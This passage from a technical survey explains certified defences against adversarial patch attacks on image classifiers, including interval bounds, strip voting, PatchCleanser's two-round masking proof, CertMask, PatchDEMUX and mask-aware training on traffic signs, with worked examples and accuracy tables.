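Chiang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit in a network could take. A pixel under the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its original value. Suppose a unit sums three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and weights 2, −1 and 1, and the patch covers only the last one. The sum must lie between 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1 and 0.4 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.9. The method carries these ranges through each layer to the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is higher than the highest possible logit of every other class, no patch in that position can change the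 label.

The calculation has to cover every position the patch could take, which is 784 for a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. The ranges also tend to be too wide. If two units copy the same pixel, their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers, so the network needs special training to keep the ranges narrow.

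This training reduces accuracy and takes a long time. For 5-by-5 patches, the best certified accuracy was 60.4% on MNIST and 30.3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 47.8% of unattacked images correctly, compared with about 89% for the same design with ordinary training. Training it on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues used a sample of positions. They thought the method was unlikely to work at the scale of ImageNet.

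### A vote over narrow strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limited how much of the classifier's evidence a patch can reach. Their network receives one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and can vote for one class, several classes or none. The class with the most votes over all strip positions is the final prediction.

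If each strip is s pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide touches only m + s − 1 of the strips. On CIFAR-10, with 5-pixel patches and 4-pixel strips, this is 8 of the 32 strips. Suppose "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 5. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from "cat" to "dog", so "cat" still wins by 17 to 13. In general, a lead of more than 2(m + s − 1) votes guarantees that no patch of this width can change the answer.

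Earlier methods of this kind, called randomised smoothing, classified tens of thousands of random versions of an image, and their guarantees held only with high probability. An image has so few strips that Levine and Feizi could classify all of them, which removes the randomness and makes the guarantee exact.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 57.6%, with 83.8% accuracy on unattacked images. The method also ran on ImageNet, but a strip 25 pixels wide often shows too little of a photograph to classify it. Certified accuracy there was 13.9% with 42-by-42-pixel patches, and accuracy on unattacked images was only 44.6%.

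### Masks that cover every possible patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest, which is nearly the whole picture. The masks come from a fixed set chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

The masks lie on a grid. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the distance between neighbouring masks (the stride s) and the width of each mask m are

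s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and a 6-by-6 grid, the stride s is (224 − 32 + 1) / 6 ≈ 32.2, rounded up to 33. Each mask is therefore 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Counting pixels from 0, the masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction. The last one starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

If a patch occupies columns 50 to 81 and rows 120 to 151, the mask over columns 33 to 96 and rows 99 to 162 covers all of it. Some mask also covers a patch in any other position, because a patch that starts too far right to fit under one mask starts within the next one.

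The grid has 36 masks. The proof also requires classifying the image with every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The order of the masks does not change the picture, so the 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs reduce to 666 distinct ones, of which 36 contain a single mask and 630 contain two different masks.

### Two rounds of masking

The defence starts by classifying the image under each of the 36 masks. An object is usually still recognisable with a small part hidden, so the answers normally agree on an ordinary photograph. When they agree, the defence returns that label.

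If the answers differ, the defence checks each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 answers match the label that mask gave in the first round, the defence returns that label. If no mask passes this check, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose the patch in the example makes a network classify a cat as "toaster", and the attacker has also designed it to produce "dog" when a mask hides its right half.

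| First mask starts at | Effect on the patch | First answer | After adding a second mask | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| column 33, row 99 | hides all of it | cat | "cat" all 36 times | return "cat" |
| column 66, row 99 | hides its right half | dog | "cat" when the second mask hides the patch | discard "dog" |
| any of the other 34 positions | leaves some or all of it visible | toaster | not checked | most common label |

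The defence returns "cat" even though 34 of the 36 first answers were "toaster". A simple majority vote would have failed here.

### Why the answer cannot be wrong

The certificate depends only on the unattacked image. If the network labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the defence's answer.

The proof rests on one fact. When a mask covers the whole patch, the attacked image and the original become identical, pixel for pixel, so the network gives both the same label. Call this mask M. The defence can return a label in three ways, and all of them give the correct one:

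- **All the first answers agree.** The answer under M is correct, so the shared answer is too.
- **A less common label passes the second round.** One of the 36 added masks is M, which removes the patch and leaves the original image under two masks. The network labels that picture correctly. The answers are unanimous, so they must all be correct.
- **The defence falls back on the most common label.** If this label were wrong, M would be among the masks that disagreed with it. Every second-round answer with M in place is correct, so M would have passed the check and the defence would already have returned the correct label.

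The argument does not depend on how the attacker computed the patch or on the network's design. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some images that fail it may be safe.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with earlier certified defences on ImageNet, using a square patch that covered 2% of the image.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
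|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's strips | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard, the best earlier method | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The vision transformer scored 84.8% without any defence, so PatchCleanser lowered its accuracy on unattacked images by less than one percentage point. PatchGuard and the strip method limit each part of the network to a small region of the image, which lowers its accuracy even without an attack.

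Xiang and colleagues compared measured and certified accuracy on 1,000 images. They computed patches against the undefended transformer and then applied the defence. Accuracy was 77.2% when the attack ran for 100 steps at one location, and 69.9% when it ran for 200 steps and tried ten locations. Certified accuracy was 63.6%, which means that no patch within the budget can push accuracy on these images below that figure.

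Certification was harder for small objects, which a mask can hide completely. It also varied by class, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for screens.

### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. In the example, a 33-pixel patch that starts at column 32 extends to column 64. The first mask ends at column 63 and the next begins at column 33, so no mask covers the whole patch and the proof fails. It is safer to assume a larger patch, but this requires larger masks, which make certification harder. Certified accuracy was 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch (8% of the image) and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch (25%).

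Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. A long, thin patch can have a small area and still stick out of a square mask. Xiang and colleagues used six mask shapes to cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when they assumed a square patch of that area. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. With two patches, the defence has to use masks in pairs, and the certificate requires correct answers under up to four masks at once.

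With PatchCleanser using 36 masks, the vision transformer took an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, about 40 times as long as without the defence. Using four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be 128 pixels wide and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

An attacked image takes even longer, because the second round may require all 666 predictions. Xiang and colleagues described a faster variant that picks two masks that gave different labels, applies both, and discards a mask if its label differs from the new prediction. On a certified image, the mask that covers the patch is never discarded. With 36 masks, the variant needs at most 71 predictions and has the same certified accuracy, but it is slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

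### CertMask's single round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to eliminate the second round of masking. They place the masks so that at least k of them cover any patch, with k = 6 in their main tests. If the answers differ and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label. With a vision transformer and a 2% patch on ImageNet, they reported 84.5% accuracy without an attack and 75.5% certified accuracy, the latter 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

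The 75.5% figure does not have the same kind of proof. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover a patch, and none proves that the vote returns the correct label. An attacker could try to design a patch that lets the correct label appear under a seventh mask and produces "toaster" under all the rest. No label would then appear exactly six times, and the defence would return "toaster". PatchCleanser's second round rules out such attacks.

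Minority Reports, an earlier defence, uses one round of masking and gives the weaker guarantee that a patch will only be detected. When Xiang and colleagues tested it with PatchCleanser's masks, it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy for detection, close to CertMask's figure. However, an attacker can make it raise an alarm on every image.

CertMask needs many more masks than PatchCleanser because its masks for a 32-pixel patch are only 48 pixels wide. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. Even so, covering every patch six times takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks by the paper's formula, which is more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs at worst. Lyu and colleagues did not report running times. The smaller masks hide less of the picture, which probably accounts for some of CertMask's higher accuracy.

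### Images with several labels

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended certificates to classifiers that list everything in a picture, such as a dog, a bicycle and several people in a street photograph. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each one. The questions can share the same masked images, so the amount of computation need not grow much with the number of labels.

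An attacker with a single patch may be unable to damage all the labels at once. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog, the bicycle or both from the classifier, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels can be certified on its own, but the patch can be in only one place, so the classifier is certain to find at least one of them. Jacob and colleagues count the vulnerable labels at each patch position and base the guarantee on the position with the most.

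The evaluation used average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the classifier finds most of the objects and most of the labels it reports are correct. The certified score is the lowest that any patch covering 2% of the image could cause.

| Images | No defence | With defence, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 80 classes | 91.1 | 85.3 | 44.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 classes | 96.1 | 92.6 | 56.0 |

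Taking positions into account raised the certified score on MS-COCO from 41.8 to 44.9. The defence lowered ordinary performance more than PatchCleanser had on ImageNet. Many objects in MS-COCO are small, so a mask can easily hide one.

### Traffic signs and training with masks

Traffic signs are difficult to defend because the part that identifies a sign is small and central. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 43 classes of German signs, using 36 masks and assuming a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, certified accuracy was only 1.7% for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50.

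The central masks caused most of the failures. The small network misclassified about 3% of images with a mask at the edge, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are hidden. One wrong answer among the 666 prevents a certificate, and none of the 651 speed-limit images received one.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. They did not change the defence or its proof. The table gives results for 2,000 test images.

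| Network and training | Defended, no attack | Certified | Defended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The attacks in the last column were static digital patches computed against the undefended networks. Without the defence, the normally trained ResNet-50 scored 76.6% on patched images, so adding PatchCleanser slightly lowered its accuracy. For the network trained with masks, the defence raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%.

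The jump from 4.8% to 60.0% overstates how much this training method improves on earlier ones, because Saxena and colleagues left Cutout out of their baseline. Cutout, which trains networks on images with two large random squares blanked out, was already part of Xiang and colleagues' standard setup. On photographs of house numbers, it had raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%. The traffic-sign results are strong evidence that the network needs training on masked images, but they don't establish that using the defence's own masks works better than Cutout. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once.

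### Checking a photograph after deployment

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to test images that are known to be clean and whose correct labels are known. A system in use knows neither of these things about a new photograph. It could run the same check with the network's own answer in place of the correct label, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this check fails on any certifiable image where a patch has changed the network's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which disagrees with the changed one, so the attacked image cannot receive a certificate. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for such an image, but the system has no proof that the label is correct.

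MRCert applies up to four masks at once and uses different rules depending on whether the image appears to contain no patch, one patch, or more than one. It can therefore certify some images that an attacker has already altered. On ImageNet with a 16-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 35.1% for attacked images, while PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, could certify none.

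### No guarantee against faint changes

A patch certificate does not cover the small changes that feature squeezing was designed to remove. A faint change to the whole image remains visible around every mask, so the masked image no longer matches the masked original and PatchCleanser's proof fails. In the strip method, the change appears in every strip, so it can affect every vote.

Levine and Feizi tested their defence on 500 CIFAR-10 images. It was much more robust to patches than an undefended network, but somewhat less accurate than that network under an iterative FGSM attack with an L∞ budget. They warned users not to mistake a guarantee against patches for general robustness.

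Interval bounds are more flexible. Researchers had already used them for L∞ budgets before they were adapted to patches by Chiang and colleagues, who also certified networks against changes to a few scattered pixels. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 90.8% when the attacker could change any four pixels, close to the 91.5% for a 2-by-2 patch. In principle, the starting ranges could allow for a patch and a faint change at the same time, but this would make the bounds looser, and none of the works discussed here reports a test of it.

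Other researchers train one network to resist several distance budgets. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) describes several such methods, most supported only by experiments. The one it lists with a mathematical guarantee works only for affine classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values plus a constant.

A defender could also combine PatchCleanser with feature squeezing by masking the image first and then squeezing it. PatchCleanser's proof holds for any classifier, including a deterministic squeezer followed by a network. The defender would have to check the 666 combinations again with the squeezer in place, and some images might lose their certificates. The remaining certificates would be valid against patches, but only the squeezer would protect against faint changes, and adaptive attackers can overcome it. The guarantee would not cover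 an attack that combined a patch with a faint change to the rest of the image.
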